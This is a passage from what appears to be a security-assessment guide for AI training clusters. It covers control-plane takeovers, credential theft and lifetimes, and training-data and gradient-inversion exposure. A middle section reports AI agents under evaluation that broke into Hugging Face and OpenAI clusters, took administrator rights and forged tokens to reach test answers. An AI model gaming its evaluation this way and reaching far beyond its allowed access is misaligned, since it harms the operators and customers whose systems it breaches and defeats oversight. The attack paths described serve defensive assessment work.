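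### From a training job to the control plane

Some attackers start with legitimate access to the cluster. Companies that rent out training services run their customers' code on shared machines, and a customer's job can do anything its environment allows. *SAPwned*, published in July 2024 by the cloud security company Wiz, shows how far such a job can get. After studying the AI platforms Hugging Face and Replicate, Wiz's researchers signed up as ordinary customers of SAP AI Core, a service for training and running models.

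Researchers ran a training job on SAP's platform in a container with tight network limits. SAP's checks blocked most of the risky settings they requested, but allowed two that let the job act as the component enforcing those limits. The job could then connect to anything on the internal network.

Few of the services there required a credential. Any machine on the network could read and change six shared file stores, which contained code and training datasets in folders labelled by customer. A logging service exposed keys to cloud storage. An old installation service for Kubernetes accepted commands from anyone, and the researchers used it to make themselves administrators of the whole cluster. They could then read the secrets that customers had stored with SAP, including keys to the customers' own accounts at other cloud providers. They also obtained credentials that could change the container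 images SAP used to build its services, so an attacker could have added malicious code to those images.

The researchers could open the training datasets before they controlled the cluster, because the file stores were open to everyone on the internal network. Capturing the control plane mattered much more for credentials, because it gave the researchers every customer's credentials at once. An assessor who assumed that a secure control plane was enough to protect the data would have misjudged this system.

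SAP first tried to fix the flaws in February 2024, but Wiz bypassed that fix within two weeks using two new flaws. SAP finished fixing all the flaws in May. Wiz states that no customer data was compromised. Its research shows that skilled people could get from a job to the control plane on one commercial platform, but it doesn't show how often real attackers do so.

An assessor can use this case to test other platforms by supposing that the network limits around a training job have failed, then asking what the job could open without a password. On SAP AI Core in early 2024, that included other customers' datasets and the service that led to control of the cluster. Wiz's researchers believe the break-in might have been a minor incident if the internal services had required their own credentials.

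This question matters inside a single company too, because a researcher who runs a downloaded program or loads a stranger's model file may be running an attacker's code with a training job's permissions.

### Stolen credentials and insiders

An attacker who has an administrator's password or key can control the coordinator without exploiting a software flaw. Academic supercomputers suffered a wave of similar break-ins in 2020. That May, the security team of EGI, a federation of research computing centres, warned that attackers were using stolen login credentials to move from one academic data centre to another and were mining cryptocurrency on the machines. ARCHER, then Britain's national supercomputer, closed to users after a break-in at its login machines, and its operators replaced all passwords and login keys.

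An ordinary user's login gives a thief only that user's rights, unless the thief finds a way to raise them, while an administrator's login can give access to everything the coordinator controls. On a cluster where people store keys carelessly, an ordinary login can give almost as much access as an administrator's. Oligo Security found that one cluster in Amazon's cloud, exposed in the first ShadowRay campaign, held credentials that would have let an intruder log in to all of the cluster's machines.

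Attackers can also create new credentials. In the second campaign, they added their own login key to the list that the root account accepts, according to Lumelsky and Elbaz. If an operator had then closed the job interface, the attackers could still have logged in with that key. An assessor should therefore ask who can log in to the coordinator as an administrator, where each of those people keeps the credential, and whether anyone would notice a new key on the list. It also helps to know whether a stolen password is enough to log in or whether a second proof is required, such as a physical security key.

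Insiders are harder to guard against because their access is legitimate. In October 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, confirmed it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research team's models. The company denied reports that the sabotage had affected 8,000 GPUs and cost it tens of millions of dollars, and said its commercial models were unaffected. The case involved sabotage, not theft, but an employee who can alter a training job can often read the data and weights it uses.

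An intern's involvement also shows that assessing only the official administrators is not enough. On many clusters, anyone who can submit a job can affect other people's work, and Ray does not isolate one developer's jobs from another's. An assessor should find out who could change what the coordinator runs, or copy a checkpoint, without a second person's approval. The assessor should also check whether each of these people can edit the log of their own actions.

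## Tracing the credentials a captured coordinator exposes

An attacker who takes over a coordinator with a stolen password will usually find many more credentials there. A training job needs several before it computes anything, because it has to download its code from a private repository, open the dataset in storage and, if it is adapting an existing model, fetch that model. While it runs, it saves checkpoints, sends results to an experiment-tracking service and communicates with other machines. Most of these services require a credential. Jobs often start when nobody is there to type a password, so people store the credentials in advance where the coordinator can pass them to the job.

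Workers also get copies of credentials. NVIDIA's instructions for running a large model on several machines put a Hugging Face token, which authorizes downloading the model, in the containers of both the leader and the workers. Those instructions are for using a finished model, but a training job that starts from an existing model needs the same kind of access. A worker should need credentials only for the jobs it is running, while the coordinator of a shared cluster may handle every team's credentials.

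People also leave credentials unprotected. An IBM team that simulates attacks for clients has broken into several companies' training environments. Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* describes a data scientist's notebook that contained the plain-text login for MLflow, a tool that tracks experiments and stores finished models. Machines that run training code also frequently have credentials in their environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts. Anyone who can read those settings can read the credentials, and usually no log records it.

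### What each kind of credential opens

| Credential | What it opens | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud role | Whatever the cloud account lets that machine do, often including reading storage | Within hours, but the machine can get a new one |
| Storage key or database password | One store, or every store in an account | When someone revokes it, unless it has an expiry date |
| Cluster service account token | The cluster's own controls, within that account's permissions | Often within a day, but the cluster can issue another |
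| SSH key | A login on every machine that accepts it | When someone removes it from those machines |
| Model-registry token | Private models; with write access, the power to replace them | When someone revokes it, unless it has an expiry date |
| Code-repository token | Private code; with write access, the programs that training machines run | When someone revokes it, unless it has an expiry date |
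| Signing key | Any account for which services accept its signature | When those services stop trusting it |

A cloud role is an identity that a cloud provider attaches to a machine. Programs on the machine get temporary credentials for the role from a local address called the metadata service, so nobody has to store a password. An attacker who can run code on the machine can get these credentials the same way. In January 2026 the security company XM Cyber showed that a user of Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and running models, could open a root shell on the head node, or coordinator, of a Ray cluster that Google managed. The user needed only a role meant for viewing, and could then take the token of the service agent, an account the platform uses to act within a customer's project.

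The account a training job runs under can have broad access. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in 2024 that a custom training job on Vertex AI ran as a service agent that could, by default, read and export everything in the project's storage buckets and BigQuery data warehouse, including datasets unrelated to the job.

An assessor needs to know whether a credential for storage or a model registry can write as well as read. Read-only access is enough to steal a model. On SageMaker, Amazon's machine learning platform, Hawkins needed only read access to the platform and to S3 storage to list the registered models and download one. Replacing a model with one that runs an attacker's code also required write access to S3. A registry typically holds the best-performing versions, which makes it easier for a thief to choose a model.

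An attacker with a code-repository token can gain control of machines that the token's owner isn't allowed to log in to. In another of Hawkins's scenarios, the team searched a shared drive, found a token for a client's code repositories, and used it to change a file in a training project. The training environment fetched the new version and ran it, which gave the team control of a machine there. That machine's environment variables could then supply more credentials.

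Which machines an SSH key can open depends partly on how the operator built them. VentureBeat reported that the private keys found in the first ShadowRay campaign could open other machines made from the same template. An assessor who finds such a key should therefore check every machine built from that template, including those in other clusters.

A signing key lets its holder create credentials. Many services accept any identity token validly signed with the right key, so a thief with the key can write tokens in other accounts' names. The service that normally issues tokens has no record of these. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) points out that a service can still reject a correctly signed token, for example if the token is meant for a different service. This is a weak defence against a thief who has the key and can choose what the token says. The key shared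 by all the machines in a Slurm cluster gives its holder similar power.

### How long a stolen credential is useful

A stolen credential is useful until it expires or someone revokes it, whichever comes first:

$$\text{useful life} = \min(E, R)$$

where $E$ is the time from the theft to the expiry date and $R$ is the time from the theft to the moment services stop accepting the credential because someone has revoked it.

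Suppose an attacker steals a one-hour token and a new 90-day key, and the operator detects the theft four days later and immediately revokes both. The token works for at most an hour, but the attacker can use the key for all four days. If the operator overlooks the key, it works for another 86 days.

Moderately shorter lifetimes help less than one might expect. Suppose a key lasts $L$ days, the operator revokes it $D$ days after the theft, and the theft is equally likely at any point in the key's life. If $L$ is at least $D$, a fraction $D/L$ of thefts come so late that the key expires first, after $D/2$ days on average. The other thieves get the full $D$ days. The average useful life is therefore

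$$D - \frac{D^2}{2L}$$

With $D = 4$, this gives 3.9 days for a 90-day key, 3.7 days for a 30-day key and 2.9 days for a 7-day key. Replacing 90-day keys with 30-day keys shortens the thief's average access by only about four hours. Using a one-hour token reduces that average to half an hour.

The calculation assumes that the operator notices the theft, and often nobody does. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* reports that a search of every public dataset on Hugging Face found 221,303 different credentials that still worked, in 6,003 datasets that anyone could download. If nobody notices that such a credential has been stolen, only an expiry date limits how long the thief can use it. Because training data can contain working credentials, a path on an assessor's map may also continue beyond a store of that data.

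Revocation can also take effect later than the operator thinks. When an operator rotates a key, or replaces it with a new one, the old key may still work. According to trackr.live, services that check signatures often keep their own copy of the list of trusted keys and refresh it on their own schedule. After an operator removes a stolen signing key from the list, each of these services still accepts tokens made with it until its copy is up to date. $R$ can therefore differ between services, and few operators have written the delays down.

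### When short lifetimes don't help

Short token lifetimes give little protection while the attacker controls the machine that issues or renews the tokens. Suppose an attacker controls a coordinator for four days, and the coordinator can request a new one-hour token whenever the old one expires. The attacker has access for those four days and up to one more hour, nearly the same as with the 90-day key.

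The short lifetime becomes useful again once the operator removes the attacker. Any copied tokens expire within an hour, including those investigators never find, while an overlooked 90-day key can keep working for months. If the attacker has copied the signing key, however, removing them from the machine doesn't stop them from making new tokens elsewhere.

For each short-lived credential, an assessor should find out which machine renews it, what the machine must present to do so, and whether the attacker controlled the machine.

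### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into several of Hugging Face's clusters, starting from one worker and gaining administrator rights mostly by using credentials it found along the way. The intrusion was on a data platform rather than a training cluster, and the worker processed datasets that users had uploaded. The agent was running on OpenAI models under evaluation and was looking for the answers to its test.

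Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) outlined the intrusion three days after it ended. A malicious dataset made the worker run the intruder's code. The intruder then gained control of the machine hosting the worker, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters. The company published a detailed timeline on 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) analyse that timeline and give the times of the main steps.

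At 10:10 UTC on 11 July, the intruder's code read the token that Kubernetes gives to containers by default. It also obtained the machine's cloud role, because containers could reach the metadata service. With that role, the intruder could identify itself to the cluster as the machine and request tokens belonging to the storage driver, a program that connects storage to containers. The cluster issued them, valid for 24 hours. The storage driver could create containers anywhere in the cluster, and no rule stopped it from giving a container full access to its host machine. By 19:53, the intruder had root on one machine.

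Six minutes later, the intruder logged in to an internal database with a fixed password from the worker's settings. The worker had disclosed those settings more than nine hours earlier, before the intruder ran any code on it, so a one-hour credential copied then would have expired.

Between 20:23 and 21:32, the intruder read the cluster's stored secrets. Delinea and trackr.live, both drawing on Hugging Face's timeline, report that a single secret contained 136 keys. Anyone with permission to read that secret could therefore take all of them. The keys included one that the intruder used to connect its own devices to the company's private network, and the credential of an internal broker that connected to many clusters.

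Hugging Face had given the broker the same credential for all of those clusters and placed it in a group with unlimited rights. The company wrote in its timeline, "One stolen system credential was therefore cluster-admin everywhere". At 22:43, the intruder used the credential to become administrator of two clusters within one second.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident puts the time from running code in one worker to administrator-level access on several clusters at under 13 hours. Hugging Face's timestamps support that, with the first step at 10:10 and the last at 22:43, 12 hours and 33 minutes later. The intruder took almost ten of those hours to get root on the first machine. Moving from there to several clusters took less than three, because by then the intruder was using credentials that the systems accepted.

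The two companies disagree on how many clusters the intruder controlled. OpenAI counts one cluster where the intruder had administrator-equivalent access and another where it created a container with full access to the host. According to Delinea's account of the timeline, the intruder reached most of the clusters that accepted the broker's credential. Some of the difference may come from counting what the intruder did in a cluster versus what it could have done. For a damage assessment, it is safer to use the larger number and map every cluster that accepted the credential.

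Delinea sells software for managing credentials, so it has a commercial reason to present the intrusion as a credential problem. It overstates the case when it says that ten of the twelve steps it lists are reads, since it labels only four that way. The intruder also needed flaws in the software that processed datasets to get in. But Delinea's main point holds, because Hugging Face itself named exposed cloud metadata, overly broad access and long-lived credentials among the weaknesses. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* reproduces the passage.

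### What the intruder reached

Although the intruder had administrator rights on several clusters, it accessed little customer content. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the intruder accessed five datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection to the test it was trying to pass. The only customer records it read were operational data about searches. OpenAI's report mentions a few rows from a private dataset and ten from a protected evaluation dataset, but doesn't make clear whether these datasets were among the five.

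The company's own losses were greater. OpenAI reports that the intruder downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for several cloud environments and the company's messaging platform. The intruder also changed a private repository and proposed a code update that never went into use.

The evidence about the stolen signing key is less settled. Delinea's analysis notes that investigators had seen forged tokens used only to read the intruder's own private datasets. OpenAI's later report describes a forged token used to download a 731 MB private file from a user's account. The file belonged to a cybersecurity benchmark, so it may be part of the five datasets already counted, but the download shows that a forged token could give access to private data.

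Some controls stopped the intruder even with administrator access to the clusters. The main production database of Hugging Face's platform accepted connections only over a private link and from approved addresses, and the intruder never connected to it. The platform also rejected 84 attempts to use its credential store and cluster keys.

Those limits explain only part of the small loss, because the intruder wanted test answers. A thief looking for valuable private models might have used the same access differently, so the five datasets this intruder took are a poor estimate of what a takeover of those clusters could expose. They provide no basis for estimating how much of a model an attacker could take from a training cluster, where the files are larger and the workers have different access.

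### Credential theft before and after a takeover

At Hugging Face, the intruder stole credentials before it controlled any coordinator. According to OpenAI, it found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset on 10 July, the day before it first ran code on a worker. It then used the worker's credentials to take control of a machine, and used secrets it read after that to become administrator of other clusters. Each control plane it captured could supply more credentials.

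OpenAI's report also describes a takeover in the company's research environment, which runs training and evaluation jobs, so it is closer to a training cluster. The company says this was separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. On 19 July, models under evaluation gained administrator rights over a Kubernetes cluster there. They then obtained tokens for OpenAI's secrets store, its cloud identity service and the system that builds and tests its software. They used these credentials to create public entry points into the cloud environment, which may have exposed a small part of its internal systems to the internet.

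In that case, control of the coordinator exposed the credentials, but stolen credentials can also give an attacker control of the coordinator. On a real cluster, both can happen several times in a single night, so the map of what can control the coordinator should include the workers, notebooks and code repositories whose credentials could lead to it. A worker with a token that can create containers anywhere in the cluster should rank near the top, even if it holds no weights and little data.

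The same episode shows that a stolen signing key can remain useful after the run that stole it has ended. During evaluations on 19 July, a different OpenAI model found a key that earlier runs had stolen from an internal server and left in a part of its storage that anyone on the system could read. The model used the key to make a new administrator token, and the server accepted it. OpenAI notes that the models didn't need to leave a program running on the server to keep their access. A search for malicious programs could therefore have found nothing while the key still worked.

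## Estimating how much training data is exposed

An attacker who controls a coordinator can get training data in three ways. The simplest is to open the stored dataset, using a credential from the coordinator or a job the coordinator can start. The attacker can also search for copies that training jobs left in caches, logs and output files. If neither works, the attacker may still be able to reconstruct some examples from the gradients that workers send, because each gradient depends on the data that produced it.

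| Route | Open to an attacker if | The most it can yield |
|---|---|---|
| Stored dataset | The coordinator, or a job it can start, can read the store | Everything the credential opens, including other projects' data |
| Copies | Jobs leave data on disks or in services the attacker can open | Anything from a few examples to the whole dataset |
| Gradients | The attacker sees updates computed from few enough examples | Examples from the training rounds the attacker observes |

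An assessor should start with the stored dataset, because an attacker who can read it has little reason to reconstruct it from gradients. The assessor should also search separately for copies, which may include records since deleted from the dataset.

Gigabytes are a poor measure of the damage. A million doctors' notes of four kilobytes each take up only four gigabytes, but patients can't change a diagnosis as they could a stolen password. Customers' chats, emails and code may contain anything people typed, including credentials. The theft of a licensed dataset can put a company in breach of its contract with the supplier. A stolen proprietary dataset, such as answers written by paid experts, may save a competitor years of work. Public web text is the least sensitive, although the way a company selected and filtered it may be a trade secret. An assessor should therefore count the people,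 customers and contracts affected as well as the files.

### Reading the stored dataset

The account that reads the data usually belongs to the training job. If the coordinator can start jobs under that account, the assessor needs to know how much data the account can read. A job that needs one dataset often has access to many, as Unit 42 found on Vertex AI. Encrypting the stored files rarely helps, because storage services normally decrypt a file for any account with permission to read it.

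Converting text into tokens for training doesn't protect it either. Each token is a number that stands for a word or part of a word, and anyone with the conversion table, which is often public, can turn the numbers back into text. Removing names and other identifying details reduces the harm, unless the original records are stored in the same place.

It is harder to tell whether the attacker actually read the data. A training job normally reads its whole dataset, so a large volume of reads isn't suspicious by itself.

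### Copies in caches, logs and outputs

Reading from shared storage can be too slow to keep GPUs busy, so jobs often copy parts of the dataset to the workers' disks. Those copies can remain after the job ends, and a later job on the same machine may be able to open them. Programs that clean the data can leave behind earlier versions, including ones that still contain people's names. On a Ray cluster, any examples that a user's driver program loads for inspection pass through the head node's memory.

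Logs hold smaller amounts of training data. An error message may include the record that caused it, and many teams send sample inputs and the model's answers to an experiment-tracking service to monitor training. Even a checkpoint can reveal some data, because language models can reproduce some passages of their training text word for word.

To find these copies, an assessor can ask the people who run the jobs where their programs write temporary files, who can open those files and what deletes them. The assessor can also ask whether the logs contain text from the training examples, and whether anyone has given a copy of the data to a supplier.

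### The Fireworks AI breaches

In October 2026, attackers twice broke into Fireworks AI, a company that runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Fireworks discovered the first breach on 6 October and that investigators linked it to a criminal group seeking money. On 23 October, attackers broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day they used the provider to reach those machines and run a program, which exposed more customer data.

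The accounts differ on when the intruders reached customers' datasets. Greig lists datasets among the losses from the second breach. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says the first breach led to the loss of "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" from a limited set of accounts. It also cites a person familiar with the second breach, who said it involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. Both breaches may have exposed datasets, but the total is unknown.

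No published account shows that the attackers captured a training coordinator. They ran a program on development machines, which they could have done through either a captured scheduler or an ordinary login. The case is therefore better evidence of where training data can be found than of how useful a coordinator is to an attacker.

The clearest account of stolen training data comes from Cursor, a Fireworks customer that makes an AI coding tool. According to its post *An update on our recent security incident*, the attacker obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks. The attacker used it to enter a storage area where Cursor shared data with Fireworks, and copied records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025, that Cursor had permission to use for training models.

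The records came from fewer than 0.05% of users, but a few contained credentials that nobody had removed. The attacker used them to get into some of Cursor's business tools and read archived source code, support conversations and further credentials. On 29 October the attacker used a stolen credential to plant a malicious copy of a popular extension in Cursor's marketplace, and up to 5,000 users may have received it. Judging the theft by the share of users in the stolen records would have badly underestimated it.

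Other customers had copied data for Fireworks to use. Notion, which makes workplace software, had used Fireworks to classify conversations so that its customers could see how they were using AI. Arghire reports in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (2026) that the attackers accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. David reports in *Fireworks AI Breach* (2026) that an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data from a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks, without setting off Uber's alerts. A map that covered only these companies' own clusters would not have shown any of this data.

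Data that Fireworks didn't keep seem to have been less exposed. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) summarizes the company's statement that several of its services, including the one that runs finished models, store no customer data by default, and that it had no evidence of leaked prompts or answers. This finding comes from the company's own investigation, which was still under way, but it agrees with Cursor's statement that the attacker did not access requests in progress.

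### How a gradient reveals an example

The third route doesn't require access to any stored data. Take the simplest part of a neural network, a linear layer with one output. It multiplies each number in its input $x$ by a weight, adds the results together and then adds another number, the bias $b$. Let $\delta$ be the error, meaning how quickly the training loss changes as the output changes. For a single example, the gradients are

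$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \delta\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \delta$$

The weight gradient is the error times the input, and the bias gradient is the error alone. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the input, as long as the error isn't zero. If the input is (2, 3) and the error is 0.5, the worker sends a weight gradient of (1, 1.5) and a bias gradient of 0.5. An attacker who sees both can divide (1, 1.5) by 0.5 and get (2, 3), without knowing the weights or the correct answer for that example.

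Averaging over a batch makes this harder. Suppose the batch also contains the input (6, 1), with an error of 1.5. The average weight gradient is then (5, 1.5) and the average bias gradient is 1, so the division gives (5, 1.5), which matches neither example. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, give the general formula, in which the result is a weighted mix of the $B$ inputs:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{B} \alpha_j x_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\delta_j}{\delta_1 + \dots + \delta_B}$$

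Here the mix is a quarter of (2, 3) and three quarters of (6, 1). The attacker can't recover these inputs from the two gradients alone, because other batches produce exactly the same gradients. One such batch is (4, 2) and (6, 1), with an error of 1 each.

Real layers have many outputs, however, and each mixes the examples in different proportions, which lets the attacker test guesses. If each input consists of 1,000 numbers and the batch contains 50 inputs, all the mixes lie in a 50-dimensional subspace of a 1,000-dimensional space. The true inputs also lie in that subspace, and a wrong guess almost certainly doesn't. The test works especially well on text, because a language model turns each token into one of a fixed list of inputs, which the attacker can try one by one. It fails when the batch contains so many tokens that the subspace fills the whole space and every guess passes.

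A more general method came first. In 2019, Zhu, Liu and Han, in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, challenged the common belief that gradients were safe to share. Their attacker starts with a random input $x'$ and label $y'$, calculates the gradient they would produce, and keeps adjusting them to bring that gradient closer to the observed one, $g$:

$$\min_{x',\,y'} \; \lVert \nabla L(x', y') - g \rVert^2$$

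They reported recovering images accurately to the pixel and text accurately to the token. These results showed that the attack was possible, but they are a poor guide to current risk. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, note that the published code targeted small, simple image networks. For text, according to *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025), the method recovered only part of the training data of BERT, an early language model.

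### Recovering text from larger batches

Attacks on language models have improved much since then. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) tested its method on GPT-J-6B, a model with six billion weights, using film reviews of up to 512 tokens. The attacker saw only the average gradient for each batch. The method first narrows the vocabulary to tokens that fit the gradient and builds candidate sentences from them. It then searches for a small set of these sentences whose combined gradients best match the observed one.

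The table gives average ROUGE-L scores over 50 batches. ROUGE-L measures how much of the original text the reconstruction contains in the right order, and 100 is a perfect match.

| Reviews in the batch | SOMP (2026) | DAGER (2024) | LAMP (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 89.3 | 58.4 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 73.5 | 39.2 | 0.3 |
| 16 | 76.4 | 31.6 | 0.1 |

A defender who relied on the 2022 results would have concluded that a batch of four reviews was safe. The attack also takes little compute. On GPT-2, a much smaller model, attacking a batch of 16 reviews took 11 to 22 minutes on a consumer graphics card, depending on how widely the attack searched.

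Li and Li still recovered meaningful text from batches of 128 reviews, on both GPT-J-6B and the newer Qwen3-8B. Such a batch holds at most 65,536 tokens, while developers training a large language model from scratch commonly use batches of several million. The result is more relevant to fine-tuning, where an organization adapts an existing model to its own text and often uses batches of this size. In federated learning, participants may take several training steps before sending an update. Li and Li found that the extra steps made reconstruction harder but did not prevent it.

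Sending a smaller update isn't enough protection either. *MineGrad* (2026) describes an attack on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added tables of numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. The attack recovers the average of a batch's inputs at a given position in the text, then searches the vocabulary for the words that best match it.

### Servers that alter the model

All the attacks on text described so far work with an "honest-but-curious" server, which runs the training correctly but studies the updates it receives. A malicious server can do more, because it chooses the weights that participants use.

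In the earlier example, the server could set the weights so that the layer responds only to inputs whose first number is below 4. In networks that use ReLU, a common function that turns negative results into zero, an input that doesn't trigger an output adds nothing to that output's gradient. The input (6, 1) drops out of the average, so the division returns (2, 3) exactly. With many outputs and several rounds, the server can divide a batch into smaller and smaller groups until each contains one input. Diana and colleagues report that an earlier attack of this kind recovered up to 1,024 images from a single batch in ten rounds.

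Diana and colleagues' attack includes an algebraic test that shows when a group contains exactly one record, which helps the attacker know which reconstructions are correct. This makes the attack more useful against tables of medical or financial data, because a wrong row of blood pressures and ages looks as plausible as a right one, whereas a person can see when a reconstructed photograph is nonsense. The attack assumes that participants apply the weights they receive without checking them, and that each returns the gradient for all its data after a single step.

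*Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes that participants check each model statistically for signs of tampering before they train it, and argues that malicious servers don't seriously threaten practical systems when these checks are in place. This is plausible for known attacks, but the checks don't protect a hospital that doesn't run them. Researchers often treat the honest-but-curious server as the realistic case, which fairly describes an operator who wants to keep its partners' trust. An intruder who has taken over the server has no reputation to protect, so an assessor should assume that the intruder could have altered the model unless there is evidence to the contrary.

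### Where reconstruction fails

Images are now harder to reconstruct than text in some realistic settings. Valadi and colleagues attacked modern image classifiers and three object detectors, using an honest-but-curious server and Zhu and colleagues' matching method. They conclude that reconstruction is improbable for well-optimized modern systems, even when the update comes from a single image. One detector, YOLOv8-nano, became vulnerable, but only when participants trained it in a mode meant for finished models.

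Most of these researchers work for Scaleout Systems, which sells federated learning software, so they have an interest in this conclusion. They did take care to give the attacker a fair chance, for example by supplying the correct labels and strengthening the existing attack. Their results don't cover malicious servers, or attackers who have a model trained on similar images to help them guess.

Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish project in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy regulator concluded that the model weights the providers exchanged might contain sensitive information that one participant could reconstruct, and the providers did not extend the project. Valadi and colleagues warn against both needless fear and false reassurance. Their experiments can't settle whether the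 regulator was too cautious, because they used images and the project used tables of patient data. The attack by Diana and colleagues suggests that such tables are at risk if the server is malicious.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server. In a common version, each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it from its own. Suppose two hospitals have updates of 4 and 6 and agree on the number 17. One sends 21 and the other sends −11. The server can't work out either update from these numbers, but they add up to 10, the correct total.

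Dang and colleagues note that this can increase both communication and computation, which is a burden for phones and sensors. If a participant drops out partway through a round, the others must help remove its random numbers or the total will be wrong. The server can also no longer inspect individual updates, so it can't easily spot a participant who sends false ones.

The total can still leak information, because adding up gradients from ten hospitals is mathematically the same as using one larger batch. An attacker who controls the server can also weaken the protection in several ways:

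- **Fake participants.** If the second hospital belongs to the attacker, who therefore knows that its update is 6, subtracting 6 from the total of 10 reveals the other hospital's update.
- **Different models for different participants.** The server can send most participants a model altered to produce updates of zero, so that the total is simply the victim's update.
- **A model that singles out one record.** If a layer responds to only one example among all the participants' data, adding the updates together doesn't hide that example.

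Secure aggregation therefore protects well against a server that only watches, but defending against a captured server also requires outside safeguards. Someone other than the server's operator should verify who the participants are, and participants should be able to confirm that they all received the same model. It also matters who supplies the participants' software, because an attacker who can send them an update to the training program may be able to switch off secure aggregation.

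### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one record from the result of a calculation. The definition that Shen and colleagues give compares two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that are the same except for one record. A randomized calculation $M$ satisfies it if, for every set of possible results $\Omega$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in \Omega] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in \Omega]$$

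A smaller privacy budget, $\varepsilon$, means stronger protection. If an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular patient's record is in the data, seeing the result with $\varepsilon = 1$ can raise that estimate to at most 73%.

To apply differential privacy to training, developers limit the size of each example's gradient so that no single record can have a large effect, then add random noise in proportion to that limit. Each training step uses more of the privacy budget, so they also have to track the total used. The limit and the noise make the model less accurate, especially when a participant has little data, as a small clinic might.

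Noise protects participants from a compromised server only if they add it before sending their updates. If the server adds the noise after combining the updates, an attacker on the server can see them before the noise is added.

Noise without this accounting provides some protection but no guarantee. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on Gemma-3-4B, a language model with about four billion weights, using 16-token texts and gradients with random noise added. The table gives the ROUGE-1 score, which measures how many words the attack recovered regardless of order, for each noise level, expressed as a standard deviation.

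| Texts in the batch | No noise | Noise of 0.0001 | Noise of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
| 2 | 98.9 | 49.6 | 38.1 |
| 4 | 99.1 | 42.2 | 27.8 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

The new attack is much harder to stop than DAGER, which recovered nothing even at a tenth of the lower noise level. The experiment doesn't show that the new attack defeats any particular privacy guarantee, because Kalikman and colleagues added noise without calculating a privacy budget. Their description of the attack as the first to succeed against federated learning defended by differential privacy is therefore too strong. In their tests, the model's accuracy barely fell until the noise exceeded 0.01, so a defender could have used ten times the highest level in the table. Noise and larger batches also work well together. At the highest noise level in the table, the score falls from 71 for one text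 to 19 for eight, and some of that 19 may come from common words.

### When gradient reconstruction matters

Gradient reconstruction matters mostly in federated training, where the server receives updates but not the participants' records. The number of records at risk is at most the product of the number of participants in each round, the number of examples behind each update, and the number of rounds whose updates the attacker could see. If 20 hospitals each used 16 records per round and the attacker watched 100 rounds, the limit is 32,000 records, or fewer if some records were used more than once. Any older updates stored on the server add to the number of rounds.

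The assessor can then judge how much of that data the attacker could have recovered. The risk is high if the server saw each hospital's update separately, the data were text and nobody added noise. It is much lower if secure aggregation worked, because the attacker would have seen only the total of the hospitals' updates in each round, covering 320 records. Evidence that the server sent out an altered model would raise the estimate again.

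In a company's own cluster, an attacker who controls the scheduler can usually start a job that reads the original data, which is faster than reconstructing it from gradients and gives an exact copy. Even if new jobs can't read the data store, each worker holds a batch in memory before computing a gradient, so an attacker who can run code on the worker can copy the examples directly. An attacker in such a cluster would need to rely on gradients only if they could see them but couldn't get into the workers. This could happen with a parameter server that exchanges only numbers with its workers, or with workers in encrypted hardware environments that keep their memory private but send out unprotected gradients.

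## Estimating how quickly model weights could be stolen

Over a connection of 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s), an attacker could copy the four gigabytes of doctors' notes from the earlier example in about half a minute. The weights of a large model would take hours, which gives the owner a chance to notice and stop the theft. That chance depends on which copy the attacker takes, how much they can compress it and how fast data can leave the cluster.

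### Where a cluster keeps its weights

During training, the weights usually exist in several places at once.

| Copy | What it contains | Can an attacker on the coordinator normally reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Worker memory | The current weights, often split across machines | Yes, if the coordinator can run code on the workers |
| Checkpoint storage | Complete saved copies, often with optimizer state | Yes, through a job that uses the training account |
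| Model registry | Finished models and the best versions so far | Only with a registry credential, which some jobs have |
| Evaluation copies | Complete weights, usually without optimizer state | Yes, if the tests run on the same cluster |

Checkpoint storage is usually the easiest target for an attacker who controls a scheduler. A checkpoint is complete and does not change, while the weights in worker memory have to be collected in pieces from many machines as training keeps changing them. An evaluation copy can be even more convenient, because the testing team may already have converted it into a ready-to-run form.

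Researchers also make untracked copies of the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the US research organization RAND, lists extra, less secure copies as one route to theft and notes that researchers may put the weights on a separate server to work with them. An assessor should therefore look for copies outside the main store before estimating how long a theft would take.

### Calculating size and transfer time

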